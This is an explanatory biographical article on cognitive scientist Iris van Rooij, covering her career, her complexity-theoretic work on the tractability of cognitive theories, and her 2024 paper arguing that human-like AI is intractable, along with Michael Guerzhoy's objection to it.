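# Iris van Rooij: career, research on the computational limits of the mind, and criticism of AI

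## Who is Iris van Rooij, and what posts has she held?

Iris van Rooij (born 1973) is a Dutch cognitive scientist and Professor of Computational Cognitive Science at Radboud University in Nijmegen, the Netherlands. She tests theories of human thinking by studying what a mind with limited time and resources could compute. If a theory assumes that people perform a calculation no brain could finish, the theory has to change. Most of this work is mathematical and appeared in journals that few people outside cognitive science read.

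People outside her field mostly know her for her views on AI. Since late 2022 she has criticised the use of generative AI in universities. In 2024 she published *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* with Olivia Guest, a colleague in Nijmegen, and others. The paper gives a mathematical argument that nobody can feasibly build a human-like mind by machine learning, but other researchers dispute it. In 2026 she and Guest warned psychologists against letting AI systems replace human thinking in research, and Radboud University publicised the warning in *Psychologists shouldn't replace thinking with AI*.

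### From psychology to computer science and back

She earned her master's degree in experimental psychology at Nijmegen in 1998. The subject had disappointed her fairly early. In a 2021 VoxWeb interview, *New professor Iris van Rooij asks the critical questions of Artificial Intelligence*, she recalled finding "no deep theory, just an accumulation of effects". An effect here is a pattern that turns up reliably in laboratory results. Her example was the Stroop effect, in which people find it hard to name the colour of the ink when they see the word "green" in red letters.

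After a year as a research assistant and lab teacher in Nijmegen, van Rooij moved to the University of Victoria in Canada in 1999. Her project was partly in theoretical computer science, a field of which she knew "little or nothing" at the time, as she wrote in her doctoral thesis, *Tractable Cognition* (2003). Helena Kadlec supervised her in psychology and Ulrike Stege in computer science. She credits Stege with teaching her most, if not all, of the computer science she knew by the end. Michael Fellows, a complexity theorist, had introduced her to the field and made the move possible, and he was later the thesis's external examiner. The thesis is about which psychological theories a brain could carry out in a realistic amount of time. According to van Rooij's CV, the Canadian Psychological Association gave it a certificate of academic excellence in 2004.

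Her first post after the doctorate was at Eindhoven University of Technology, in human-technology interaction, the study of how people use machines. She was a postdoctoral researcher there from 2003 and an assistant professor from 2006. She won the teaching award of the master's programme for 2005/2006.

In 2007 she returned to Nijmegen, this time to the AI department. Radboud gave her tenure as an assistant professor in 2010 and made her an associate professor in 2015. She became a full professor on 1 July 2021, according to LNVH, the Dutch network of women professors. She did not announce the promotion, which surprised her interviewer at VoxWeb because she was so active on social media. As a student in the 1990s she had wondered where the female professors were and had resolved to be the first one there. Other women became professors there before her, though women still held only about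 30 per cent of Nijmegen's chairs in 2021. She called the appointment less a personal milestone than one "for the larger discourse", and said her work had hardly changed.

In 2008, van Rooij designed a new curriculum for the international master's programme in AI at Radboud University. She chaired the programme's degree committee from 2008 to 2015, then served as interim head of both the bachelor's and master's programmes in 2015–2016. From 2009 she also taught a master's course called Cognition & Complexity, on the same subject as her thesis. The school that grew up around these programmes had about 800 students in 2024, according to a university vacancy notice. The master's programme now includes a specialisation in computational cognitive science.

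From 2015, van Rooij was also an adjunct professor of computer science at Memorial University of Newfoundland in Canada, and her CV from about 2017 lists the post as current. Todd Wareham, who is at Memorial, wrote *Cognition and Intractability* (van Rooij, Blokpoel and colleagues, 2019), a textbook on complexity analysis, with her and two Nijmegen colleagues. The title page of van Rooij and Guest's *Combining Psychology with Artificial Intelligence* lists her Nijmegen addresses and an affiliation with Aarhus University in Denmark, at its department of linguistics, cognitive science and semiotics and its Interacting Minds Centre.

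Her best-known honour is the Distinguished Lorentz Fellowship for 2020/21, which the Netherlands Institute for Advanced Study (NIAS) runs with the Lorentz Center, a workshop centre for scientists in Leiden. According to the Lorentz Center's *Nominate now*, the fellowship goes each year to a leading researcher whose work connects the humanities and social sciences with the natural and technological sciences, and candidates need a nomination from a prominent Dutch academic. NIAS formally presented the fellowship to her on 26 November 2020, and she used it for a project on how psychologists can build better theories.

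Van Rooij currently heads Radboud's Department of Cognitive Science and AI. In *Critical AI Literacy for Research Integrity*, van Rooij (2026) also mentions her seat on the committee that wrote the 2027 edition of the Netherlands Code of Conduct for Research Integrity, the shared standards of Dutch universities and research organisations. She and Marcela Suarez, a lecturer at Radboud, lead the School of AI's project on critical AI literacy, the ability to judge what people call AI, what they claim for it and whether using it is acceptable.

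### An AI department beside psychology

Van Rooij is also a principal investigator at the Donders Institute for Brain, Cognition and Behaviour, a network of six partners on the Nijmegen campus. The institute has more than 1,000 researchers from 35 countries, who work on subjects ranging from molecules to communities. She works in the Donders Centre for Cognition, which belongs to the Faculty of Social Sciences and covers both human thinking and AI. Radboud University's *Donders Centre for Cognition* page describes that combination as a particular strength of the centre.

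She leads the Computational Cognitive Science group there. The group works on the foundations of the field, asking what a good explanation of a mental ability looks like and whether a proposed one could work. According to an older group page from the Donders Institute, the abilities she most wants to explain are inference, prediction, analogy and communication, and she has no patience with "just so stories", explanations that sound right but specify nothing. The group uses several styles of model. Radboud University's *Computational Cognitive Science* page lists neural networks, logic, probability and simple rules of thumb, among others.

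At most universities, AI belongs to computer science. Radboud put it in the social sciences faculty, next to psychology, which van Rooij called an "extraordinary situation" in 2021. Tilburg University, also in the Netherlands, has a similar arrangement, combining AI with cognitive science in its School of Humanities and Digital Sciences. Marie Postma, who heads the department there, defends this in ict-research.nl's *AI research at Tilburg University* (2022), arguing that questions about human thinking inspired many of AI's goals when the field began in the 1950s.

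Radboud University's *Prof. I.J.E.I. van Rooij (Iris)* page lists her job as "Professor - Artificial Intelligence", so it is accurate to call her an AI professor who criticises AI. In a computer science faculty, a professor of AI would normally build AI systems or prove things about them. Van Rooij trained as a psychologist, and in Nijmegen she can hold such a chair while working on theories of the mind. Her expertise is in cognitive theory and computational complexity, not in building large language models. She does have some experience with neural networks, having published a paper in *Cognition* in 2009 with Stefan Frank and Pim Haselager on whether such networks can show systematicity, roughly the ability to understand new combinations of familiar parts.

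She also works alongside people who build AI. The department's stated aims, according to Radboud University's *Artificial Intelligence* page, include understanding natural intelligence and creating "cutting-edge AI algorithms". Radboud's AI staff are now spread over three departments, according to the university's *DCC* page: Machine Learning and Neural Computing, Human Centered Intelligent Systems, and the one she heads, where Guest also works. *What Does 'Human-Centred AI' Mean?* (Guest, 2025) defines AI as a relationship between people and technology in which an artefact appears to do some of a person's cognitive labour, which makes an abacus a fair example to study. This view gives some idea of how far her department can be from an engineering one.

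### What a computational cognitive scientist does

When VoxWeb's interviewer asked about the professorship, van Rooij explained what computational cognitive science is. She described cognitive science as the study of human thought by several disciplines together, with "thought" including perception, movement, decisions and language. Computational cognitive science starts from the idea that these abilities can be explained as computations and therefore modelled. She added that this has little to do with laptops, because any physical system that can carry out a computation counts, including, on this view, the brain.

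Van Rooij studies how scientists think about thinking, including what makes a model of the mind good and when such a model explains anything.

The first requirement is to say exactly what the ability is. In her thesis van Rooij does this with a function, in the mathematical sense of a rule that assigns an output to every possible input. Let *I* be the set of all inputs that a person might face in some task, and *O* the set of all possible outputs. The ability is then a mapping

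Π: *I* → *O*

which assigns to each input *i* an output Π(*i*). The thesis illustrates this with the task of hearing a faint tone in noise. The input is a sound, which either contains the tone or doesn't, and the output is "yes" or "no". Signal detection theory, a standard account of such tasks, splits the function into two smaller ones. The first turns the sound into an impression of a certain strength, a point on a line. The second compares that point with a threshold and answers "yes" if the point lies above it. Researchers in this field call an ability described in this way a cognitive capacity.

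The description deliberately leaves a lot out. Two children who add 8 and 5, one on her fingers and one from memory, compute the same function by different processes. Van Rooij uses the vision scientist David Marr's distinction between three questions about any cognitive system: what it computes, by what procedure, and how the brain or machine physically carries out the procedure. Specifying a function answers only the first question. It doesn't require believing that the mind contains inner pictures or symbols, a long-running dispute in the field that van Rooij explicitly sets aside.

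There is a lot to study about a function, because it is a mathematical object, and mathematicians can often work out how hard one is to compute.

### Tractable and intractable

Alan Turing gave the first widely accepted definition of computation in 1936, and for decades the main question was whether a machine could compute a given function at all. By the 1970s computer scientists were also asking whether a machine could compute it in a practical amount of time. Some functions are computable in principle, but the number of steps grows so fast with the size of the input that no realistic machine could finish.

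Someone picking a team from 60 people could compare every person with every other, which takes about *n*² steps for *n* people, or 3,600 here. Examining every possible team would mean checking 2⁶⁰ teams, or about 10¹⁸, because each person is either in or out. A computer that checked a billion teams a second would need about 36 years.

| Items (*n*) | Steps if the work grows as *n*² | Steps if it grows as 2ⁿ | Time for 2ⁿ steps at a billion a second |
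|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 400 | about 1 million | a thousandth of a second |
| 30 | 900 | about 1 billion | 1 second |
| 40 | 1,600 | about 1 trillion | 18 minutes |
| 50 | 2,500 | about 10¹⁵ | 13 days |
| 60 | 3,600 | about 10¹⁸ | 36 years |
| 70 | 4,900 | about 10²¹ | 37,000 years |

Up to about 30 items, the difference hardly matters. Beyond that, the computation becomes impractical, and faster hardware does little to help. A machine a thousand times as fast would get through the 60 people in about two weeks, but adding ten more people would bring the time back up to 37 years. Splitting the work among a thousand machines, or a thousand groups of neurons, would help no more than that. So van Rooij can draw conclusions about brains without knowing exactly how fast they are, which matters because nobody knows what counts as one "step" in a brain.

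Computer scientists usually call a function tractable if some procedure can compute it in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps is limited by a fixed power of *n*, such as *n*² or *n*³. If no procedure can, the function is intractable. This definition is a bit rough, because it counts a procedure that takes *n*¹⁰⁰ steps as fast, though it would be useless in practice. Van Rooij concedes this in her thesis, but replies that such cases rarely come up and that what matters for her purposes is that exponential procedures are impractical.

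A function is intractable only if every procedure for computing it is slow. The idea that difficulty belongs to the function itself goes back to Alan Cobham in 1965, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science. Suppose each of the 60 people has a positive or negative score, and the best team is the one with the highest total. Checking all 2⁶⁰ teams would find it, but picking everyone with a positive score finds it in 60 steps, so this function is tractable. If the value of a team also depends on who gets along with whom, that shortcut fails, and nobody has found another that is both quick and right in every case. Several of the theories of human thinking that van Rooij examined in her thesis require people to compute functions of this harder kind.

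## What did her research show about the limits of the mind?

The central claim of van Rooij's 2003 doctoral thesis, called the Tractable Cognition thesis, is that only tractably computable functions can describe human cognitive capacities. A theory that breaks this rule may still fit laboratory data, because experiments tend to use tasks with so few items that even an exponential-time procedure finishes quickly.

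The claim was not new. *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (2023), which extends it to moral judgement, credits four earlier researchers with the idea that mental abilities must be computable in polynomial time. One of them, Marcello Frixione, argued for it explicitly in 2001. Van Rooij named this version P-Cognition, after P, the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time. It was the standard view in cognitive science, but she thought it was too strict.

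### What NP-hard means

Most of the evidence that a theory is intractable comes from showing that its function is NP-hard. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems whose "yes" answers are easy to check. In the earlier example of choosing a team from 60 people, the team's value depends on who gets along with whom. It may be very hard to find out whether any team scores at least 100 points, but anyone given such a team can quickly add up its score. A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP can be translated into it in polynomial time. A fast method for an NP-hard problem would therefore give a fast method for every problem in NP.

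Stephen Cook proved the first problem NP-hard in 1971. Researchers have since proved hundreds more NP-hard, usually by translating a known NP-hard problem into the new one. Nobody has found a polynomial-time method for any of them. Most computer scientists think none exists, but this remains unproved. Van Rooij's results depend on that assumption, as do all others in this area.

Psychologists had reacted to such results in different ways. Mike Oaksford and Nick Chater gave up on logic as a model of everyday reasoning because checking whether a set of beliefs is consistent is NP-hard. Van Rooij considers this unreasonable because one hard function doesn't invalidate a whole framework, and because the probabilistic framework they preferred has the same problem, as they admitted. John Tsotsos took the approach she recommends. When he found that searching an image without guidance is NP-hard,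 he kept his model of vision but added knowledge of what the viewer is looking for, which narrows the search.

### Finding the source of the difficulty

To repair a theory in this way, it helps to know which part of the input causes the trouble. Van Rooij used parameterized complexity theory, which Rod Downey had developed with Michael Fellows, who had brought her to Victoria. As far as she knew, only Todd Wareham had applied it to cognition before her.

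If 30 people are available for a team and some pairs clash, finding the largest team without a clash by checking every possible team means checking 2³⁰ teams, about a billion. If leaving out five people is enough, there is a shorter search. At least one person in any clashing pair has to go, so the search picks a pair and tries both options, removing one person or the other. It then does the same with another clashing pair among those who remain. After five removals, there are at most 2⁵, or 32, sequences of removals to check. At about 30 steps each, the whole search takes at most about 960 steps.

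If *k* of *n* people have to go, this method takes about 2ᵏ × *n* steps. The table compares it with two cruder methods for *k* = 5.

| People (*n*) | Checking every possible team | Checking every group of five to leave out | Following clashes (32 × *n*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | about 1 billion | 142,506 | 960 |
| 100 | about 10³⁰ | about 75 million | 3,200 |
| 1,000 | about 10³⁰¹ | about 8 trillion | 32,000 |

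A problem is fixed-parameter tractable if some method solves it in at most *f*(*k*) × *n*ᵃ steps, where *f* depends only on the parameter *k*, and *a* is a constant. *Parameterized Complexity Results for a Model of Theory of Mind* (2016), a paper van Rooij co-wrote on reasoning about other people's beliefs, explains that such a method remains efficient for large inputs as long as *k* is small, because any very rapid growth is confined to *k*. Checking every group of five doesn't qualify, because the work grows roughly as *n*⁵, and the power of *n* rises with *k*. No fundamentally better method seems to exist for some problems, such as finding *k* people who between them are friends with everyone else.

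Van Rooij's version of the Tractable Cognition thesis, FPT-Cognition, requires only that a cognitive capacity be fixed-parameter tractable for parameters that are small in real life. This is looser than P-Cognition, which requires polynomial time. Every polynomial-time function meets van Rooij's requirement, and so do many NP-hard ones. In *The Tractable Cognition Thesis* (2008), van Rooij argued to a wider audience that psychologists who insist on polynomial time risk rejecting true theories.

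The drawback is that nobody has defined "small". In *Sources of complexity in subset choice*, van Rooij, Stege and Kadlec (2005) assumed for illustration that one mental operation takes a tenth of a second. At that speed, going through a billion teams would take 3.4 years, and the 960 steps would take 96 seconds. The same method would need 13 minutes with *k* = 8 and 36 days with *k* = 20. So a psychologist who defends a theory this way also has to find out how large *k* is for real people, which can't be determined mathematically. Van Rooij acknowledges this in her thesis.

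### Four theories under analysis

Van Rooij tried the method on theories of four abilities: coherence reasoning, subset choice, binary-cue prediction and visual matching.

The philosopher Paul Thagard's theory of coherence is meant to cover many kinds of reasoning, including a juror's. The juror has a set of claims, some evidence and some explanations. If two claims support each other, the juror should accept both or reject both, and if they conflict, the juror should accept one and reject the other. Each of these links between claims has a weight, and the juror looks for the combination of accepted and rejected claims that satisfies the links with the largest total weight. Thagard and Karsten Verbeurgt proved in 1998 that finding that combination is NP-hard, and Thagard later called coherence problems "inherently" intractable.

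Van Rooij showed that this goes too far, because a hard problem can have easy special cases. If all the links can be satisfied at once, the juror can accept one claim and follow the links from there to settle the others. The problem is also fixed-parameter tractable when few claims conflict with anything. The juror can try every way of accepting or rejecting those few, each time using a polynomial-time method to settle the rest. The number of steps grows as 2 to the power of the number of conflicting claims, times the cube of the total number of claims.

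This is an improvement on "inherently intractable", but it may not be fast enough for a juror. With 100 claims, six of them in conflict, the formula gives 64 million steps, or 74 days at a tenth of a second each. A brain that does many things in parallel would be faster, and a better method may exist. Still, some researchers would call P-Cognition too generous. Laura Martignon and Michael Schmitt thought that anything slower than *n*² was too complicated for a mind. Van Rooij replies that a fixed-parameter method can be faster than an *n*² method when the parameter is small. That is correct, but it doesn't help this method, whose number of steps grows with *n*³.

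Subset choice is the problem of picking several things whose values interact. In the 2005 paper, an imaginary customer likes pepperoni and salami better than ham and pineapple when each comes alone, but prefers the pair of ham and pineapple to the pair of pepperoni and salami. Adding up the separate values cannot explain this, but a theory that includes the interactions can, although it is NP-hard.

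In her thesis, van Rooij looked for the source of the difficulty in a simplified version of the task, where every option is worth one point and every clashing pair subtracts one. The problem is almost certainly not fixed-parameter tractable if the parameter is the total value the person is aiming for, but it is if the parameter is how far that target exceeds the value of taking every option. The task therefore stays manageable for someone who would be nearly satisfied with taking them all. When some options are worth more than others, the second parameter is enough only in combination with a limit on how much any single option is worth.

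A small change to a task can greatly change how hard it is to compute, even when a psychologist might well have treated the two versions as the same task. When every option subtracts one point and certain pairs add one, finding the best subset takes only polynomial time. Requiring the person to pick an exact number of options makes the task NP-hard again.

Her results for the other two abilities are more limited. Binary-cue prediction means using yes-or-no cues to judge which of two things scores higher on some scale, and the hard part is finding the best order in which to consult the cues. This problem is fixed-parameter tractable if the parameter is the number of cues, but trying every order of ten cues means testing 3.6 million possibilities. Visual matching means finding the part of an image that matches a target. An existing method for this is feasible as long as the threshold for a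 match is a small number. Van Rooij ended with a list of 16 open problems, including whether finding the best cue order becomes easier when only a few errors are allowed.

### Wareham, Kwisthout and Blokpoel

Van Rooij did most of her later work on intractability with others. *Identifying Sources of Intractability in Cognitive Models*, which she wrote with Evans, the computer scientist Wareham, who specialises in analogy, and other colleagues, uses models of analogy to show how restricting the inputs can make an intractable model tractable. Johan Kwisthout, her postdoc from 2012 to 2016 and later an assistant professor in Nijmegen, studies reasoning under uncertainty and describes his interests as "Where Bayes, Turing, and Fodor meet". Mark Blokpoel took his master's degree with her in 2010 and his doctorate in 2015, then stayed as a postdoc. He studies communication, including how people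 understand a foreigner who improvises gestures.

*Cognition and Intractability*, a 2019 textbook by van Rooij and three co-authors, applies the techniques to coherence, analogy, and communication as a form of probabilistic inference. It also has a chapter on common objections, which they had been answering for years.

### Approximation, heuristics and evolution

The most common objection is that the brain doesn't need the exact answer. People raise it most often about Bayesian models, which describe the mind as updating probabilities as evidence arrives. The exact calculations are NP-hard, and modellers often say that the brain approximates them. In a letter titled *Bayesian Intractability Is Not an Ailment That Approximation Can Cure*, Kwisthout, Wareham and van Rooij (2011) pointed out that for Bayesian inference in general, even getting close to the right answer is NP-hard.

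Van Rooij had already said in her thesis that if a rough answer is good enough, the modeller should state how rough it can be, so that others can check whether finding it is tractable. Approximation can still be a solution, but the modeller has to show that it works. Kwisthout's group later took up this question. According to an undated Donders Institute page, his doctoral student Nils Donselaar was looking for conditions that are plausible for a real brain and make approximate inference tractable.

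A related suggestion is that people use heuristics, quick rules of thumb that usually do well but aren't guaranteed to. Thagard and Verbeurgt had said this about coherence. Van Rooij, Wright and Wareham (2012), in *Intractability and the use of heuristics in psychological explanations*, call such explanations "dysfunctional". A heuristic for an intractable function gives a different output from the function on at least some inputs. If people use the heuristic, they aren't computing the function, and the theory that says they are is false. The remedy, again, is to change the theory. The argument works well against Thagard, who wanted to keep both the function and the heuristic. It has less force against psychologists who never claimed that people maximise anything and offer the heuristic itself as the theory.

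Some defenders of rational models go further and say that people only behave as if they did the calculations. On this view, a model explains why people behave as they do but leaves open how they do it, so its intractability wouldn't matter. Van Rooij, Kwisthout and colleagues (2018) disagree, because behaving as if one had computed a function still requires producing its outputs in a realistic amount of time.

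The last proposed way around intractability is to appeal to evolution. People might have a toolbox of heuristics, each suited to its own kind of situation, or many specialised mental modules, or a mind that makes the best use of limited computing power. In each case, the difficult search for a workable design would have happened long ago through natural selection. Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues (2020) examined all three proposals and concluded that they only move the intractability from the mind to evolution, which would have had to find the right toolbox, modules or trade-off among an astronomical number of possibilities. Patricia Rich is a philosopher, and her co-author Ronald de Haan is a complexity theorist.

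This is the weakest of the replies, though it does challenge anyone who uses evolution to fill a gap. Evolution had hundreds of millions of years and vast populations. Exponential growth in the computation required would exceed even those resources, but only if evolution had to solve the problem in general. It may only have had to reach some workable mind, on one planet, by whatever route was available. A proof that no fast method works for every case doesn't show how hard that case was.

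### Small problems and finite brains

The same worry applies to the whole approach. Complexity theory concerns what happens as inputs grow without limit, as *Tractability and the computational mind* (2019) notes, but brains are finite. NP-hardness concerns the hardest inputs of each size, which people may never encounter.

Van Rooij agrees that intractability isn't an issue when the input is small, but "small" can mean very small. According to the 2005 paper, someone who checks every subset of pizza toppings can handle 11 toppings in five minutes, or 21 if the brain runs a thousand operations at once. Considering the average case often doesn't help either. Someone searching through all subsets for a particular one will check half of them on average, which is still an exponential number.

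Van Rooij argues that if the hardest cases never occur, the theory should exclude them. It would then describe a different function, which researchers can analyse separately. This is good advice for theorists, but it also makes the Tractable Cognition thesis very hard to refute. When people do well at a task that the best theory makes intractable, van Rooij concludes that either the theory or the definition of tractability is wrong, because her assumptions rule out people computing something intractable. Her work therefore mainly establishes a limit on theories and doesn't measure what people can do. It shows that a particular account of coherence or choice can't be right in its general form, and often where to look for a better one.

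*A Note On Tractability and AI* (2013) interprets P-Cognition more modestly, as the claim that people can comfortably solve non-trivial instances of a problem, of a size that depends on the problem. Experiments give the approach some support. *Tractability and the computational mind* describes several cases in which P-Cognition fails and the fixed-parameter version does better. But in one case of reasoning about other people, the tasks people find difficult aren't the ones that are hard according to complexity theory.

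### How hard is cognitive science?

In *How Hard is Cognitive Science?* (2021), Rich, de Haan, Wareham and van Rooij applied the same tools to their own discipline. They imagined a researcher spared the usual problems, with complete, error-free data about a mind that computes only tractable functions. The data are a list of situations and the behaviour that follows each. The researcher must find a description of a function, written in some formal language and at most *K* symbols long, that fits the whole list.

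Even so, the results are discouraging. *Intractability in Cognitive Science*, a post on the philosophy blog Against Professional Philosophy, sets out the paper's eight theorems. If descriptions can be any length, then for some languages no procedure can solve the problem. If they are limited to *K* symbols, a researcher can always try every description, but there are more than 10³⁰ of them when each symbol is a 0 or a 1 and *K* is 100. For some languages the problem is NP-hard, so there is probably no fast way to solve it in general. The same holds for finding the step-by-step procedure behind the behaviour. Checking a proposed explanation, however, takes only polynomial time.

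The qualifier "for some languages" means that the theorems rule out only a fast method that works whatever language the theory is written in. Fast methods may still exist for languages that cognitive scientists have good reason to use. The objection about worst cases also applies, since actual minds may not be among the ones that are hard to work out. The blog presents the theorems as evidence against the view that the mind is a machine, but that doesn't follow, because a machine can be very hard to figure out from its behaviour. Rich and colleagues used the theorems to argue for a variety of methods in cognitive science, since no single procedure can be relied on to find the right theory.

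## Did her 2024 paper prove that human-like AI is out of reach?

*Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* doesn't prove that human-like AI is out of reach. It is about an engineer looking for a program that behaves like a person, whereas the 2021 paper on cognitive science was about a researcher looking for a theory that fits a mind's behaviour. The mathematics is similar, and both problems are intractable in general. But the 2024 theorem covers learning from data of almost any kind, and nobody has shown that learning from human behaviour is one of the hard cases.

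Van Rooij and colleagues posted the preprint on 1 August 2023, and the journal *Computational Brain & Behavior* published the paper online on 27 September 2024. Two of the five co-authors, Ronald de Haan in Amsterdam and Patricia Rich in Bayreuth, had also worked on the 2021 paper. The other three are Olivia Guest, who has simulated the effects of damage in neural networks; Federico Adolfi, who works at a neuroscience institute in Frankfurt and at the University of Bristol; and Antonina Kolokolova, a computer scientist at Memorial University.

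### Dr. Ingenia's task

The imaginary engineer, Dr. Ingenia, wants to use machine learning to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the breadth of a human mind. Ingenia has a source of examples, each pairing a situation with something a person might do in it, such as a question and a reply. The source is called 𝒟, for distribution, because some pairs turn up more often than others.

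Ingenia works under much better conditions than real engineers, who mostly train their systems on text and images taken from the internet without much context. Ingenia's examples contain no errors and come straight from the true distribution, and Ingenia may use any learning method, including one that nobody has invented yet. Van Rooij and colleagues also grant that thinking is a form of computation, so a program that behaves like a human must exist, and they grant that it runs quickly. The only difficulty is finding it, so the result would hold even if the Tractable Cognition thesis is true and everything people do is tractable.

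They call the formal problem AI-by-Learning. Given a number *K* and a way of drawing examples from 𝒟, the task is to find a program *A*, at most *K* symbols long, that satisfies

Pr[*A*(*s*) ∈ *B*ₛ] ≥ |*B*ₛ| / |*B*| + ε(*n*)

Here *s* is a situation drawn at random, *B* is the set of all possible behaviours, and *B*ₛ is the set of behaviours a person might show in situation *s*. The left side is the probability that the program does something human-like. The fraction on the right is the probability that a random choice would. The last term, ε(*n*), is the margin by which the program has to beat chance, where *n* is the length of a situation's description.

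If 5 of 100 possible behaviours are human-like, guessing produces a human-like one 5 per cent of the time. A program must beat that rate by a margin that may shrink as the length of the situations, *n*, grows, provided it stays above 1 divided by some fixed power of *n*. With a margin of 1/*n* and situations 1,000 symbols long, a program passes if 5.1 per cent of its responses are human-like. The learning method may also fail most of the time, because it has to find such a program only with a probability δ(*n*) that can shrink in the same way.

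Van Rooij and colleagues prove that even this is intractable. They call the result the Ingenia Theorem.

### How the proof works

The proof starts from a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance, which Shuichi Hirahara showed to be intractable in 2022. Someone draws examples, each a string of *n* zeros and ones with a label of 0 or 1. Either some efficient program of at most *k* symbols predicts every label correctly, or no program of that size does noticeably better than a coin flip, and the problem is to determine which.

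The two cases are very different but hard to tell apart, because labels can follow a strict rule and still look random to anyone who doesn't know the rule, as an encrypted message does. There are also far too many programs to try them all.

Now suppose that Ingenia had a fast method for AI-by-Learning. It could settle the question like this:

1. Treat the strings as situations and the labels as behaviours. There are two behaviours, one of them right, so chance is 50 per cent. Set *K* equal to *k*.
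2. Run the learning method and test the program it produces on fresh examples.
3. Repeat this many times and keep the best program. If the method works once in 100 runs, the probability that 500 runs all fail is below 1 per cent.
4. If the best program clearly beats 50 per cent, a perfect program exists, because in the other case no program of that size could do so. If no program beats 50 per cent, there is almost certainly no perfect one.

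The test in step 4 works because the largest possible advantage over a coin flip in the "chance" case shrinks almost exponentially as strings get longer, much faster than a margin of 1/*n*. For strings of 10,000 symbols, it could be about 1 in 10³⁰, while a learning method with a margin of 1/*n* would have an advantage of 1 in 10,000. A few hundred million examples are enough to detect that advantage. This number is large, but it grows only polynomially.

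So a fast method for AI-by-Learning would also be a fast method for Perfect-vs-Chance, which is NP-hard. Like van Rooij's earlier results, the conclusion that no such method exists depends on an unproved assumption that most experts accept. Here the assumption is that no fast method can solve NP-hard problems, even one that makes random choices and is occasionally wrong.

The proof depends on the limit on program length. In the "chance" case, a program longer than *k* symbols might still predict the labels well, so the argument doesn't rule out a method that can write longer programs. Van Rooij and colleagues treat *K* as the engineer's available memory. Ingenia can buy more memory, but then faces the same problem with a larger *K*.

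### Guerzhoy's objection

Michael Guerzhoy, who teaches at the University of Toronto, accepts that a proof of this kind can work but thinks it proves something else. In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024), he points out that 𝒟 stands for human behaviour in the description of Ingenia's task, but in the proof it can be any distribution from which a computer can draw examples in polynomial time. The appendix requires the method to succeed "regardless of the distribution", although Ingenia only needs one that works for human behaviour.

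Human behaviour has structure. Chess players follow the rules of chess, and people seldom answer a question with a random string of letters. The distributions that no algorithm can feasibly learn can be very different. Their labels might come from a cryptographic hash function, which scrambles its input so thoroughly that recovering it is infeasible. Computer scientists have known since Leslie Valiant's work in 1984 that some functions are easy to compute but hard to learn from examples. Guerzhoy reads the Ingenia Theorem as another result of that kind.

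If the proof worked for human behaviour, it would also work for tasks that computers can already do. ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs, and a neural network learned to classify them well in 2012. Guerzhoy replaces "human behaviour" with "ImageNet labels" throughout the proof and finds that nothing in the mathematics changes, so the proof would imply that learning to classify ImageNet is intractable. In case the network just got lucky with a hard problem, Guerzhoy adds a much simpler task, separating images with an average brightness below 128, on a scale from 0 to 255, from brighter ones. A program can do this by averaging the pixels, but the proof would imply that learning it is intractable too.

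This objection seems decisive against the paper's main claim, and it is very close to van Rooij's own reply to Thagard about coherence. *Reclaiming AI* calls the creation of human-like AI "intrinsically" intractable without examining whether human behaviour is an easy special case. Van Rooij recommends analysing such special cases separately in theories of the mind, but nobody has yet done so for this one.

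Applying the theorem to people raises another problem. Van Rooij and colleagues grant that a human-like program exists. A method that ignored the examples and printed that program would be fast and correct for humans, though useless for other distributions. So the human case on its own can't be intractable in the formal sense. Nobody knows what the program is, and finding it may be extremely hard, but NP-hardness doesn't measure that kind of difficulty.

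Van Rooij and colleagues regard their result as a lower bound, meaning the real task must be at least as hard as Ingenia's. Perfect data and a low pass mark make Ingenia's task easier, but Guerzhoy replies that having to handle every distribution may make it harder, so the task real engineers face could be either harder or easier than Ingenia's.

### Could the proof be repaired?

One way would be to describe human behaviour mathematically and prove that learning it is hard. That would be difficult, since no one has a precise definition of "human-like". Van Rooij has stressed that the distribution 𝒟 isn't completely arbitrary, because a fast process has to be able to generate the examples. Guerzhoy considers this condition far too weak, because it also allows distributions full of gibberish that no person would produce.

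A second way would be to find something that people do and machines can't learn. This looks more promising, because van Rooij and colleagues note that people can in principle carry out any algorithm with pen and paper, and some algorithms produce output that no learner can predict. But the hard cases may not be interesting. If someone encrypts a message with a secret random key that is used only once, no method can predict the result from other examples, but an AI that failed to predict it would hardly be less human-like. An algorithm may also be much easier to learn if the data include the intermediate steps as well as the answer.

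Any repair would also have to deal with inductive bias, the built-in tendency of a learning method to find some patterns more easily than others. Convolutional networks, the kind that succeeded on ImageNet, look for the same features in every part of an image, which suits photographs. No learning method is better than any other when averaged over all possible problems, so success depends on how well the method suits the data. Guerzhoy doesn't claim to know a bias that suits human behaviour in general. Nobody may ever find one, but that hasn't been proved either.

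*Computational Brain & Behavior* published a version of Guerzhoy's objection in 2026. Van Rooij and her co-authors do not appear to have published a reply, and she has continued to present the result as established.

Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, adds a more speculative argument. Physical processes produced human beings, so if producing creatures with human-level language is intractable, either the standard assumption in complexity theory is false or something exponentially unlikely happened on Earth. This is less convincing than the original objection. A problem can be intractable in general but manageable in the particular case of human evolution, and Guerzhoy uses the same distinction against van Rooij. Evolution also didn't learn from samples of human behaviour, so it wasn't solving Ingenia's problem.

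### Inevitability, decoys and theory

Van Rooij and colleagues draw several conclusions from the theorem, and some depend on it more than others.

The paper's most modest conclusion is that nobody is entitled to call AGI inevitable. Van Rooij and her co-authors argue that this claim requires a fast procedure that is certain to find a human-like program, and that their theorem rules out such a procedure. For the reasons above, the theorem does not rule it out. Still, Guerzhoy agrees that there is no proof that AGI is inevitable, and engineers who call it inevitable are making a forecast.

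Van Rooij and colleagues also draw a much stronger conclusion, that any system built in the next few decades or so is "astronomically unlikely" to resemble a human mind, or even one substantial part of it such as language or reasoning. They call existing systems decoys. They reason that engineers must have built these systems with fast methods, or with slow methods cut short, and that neither could have solved an intractable problem. They add that building a mind piece by piece wouldn't help, because putting the pieces together would then have to be intractable.

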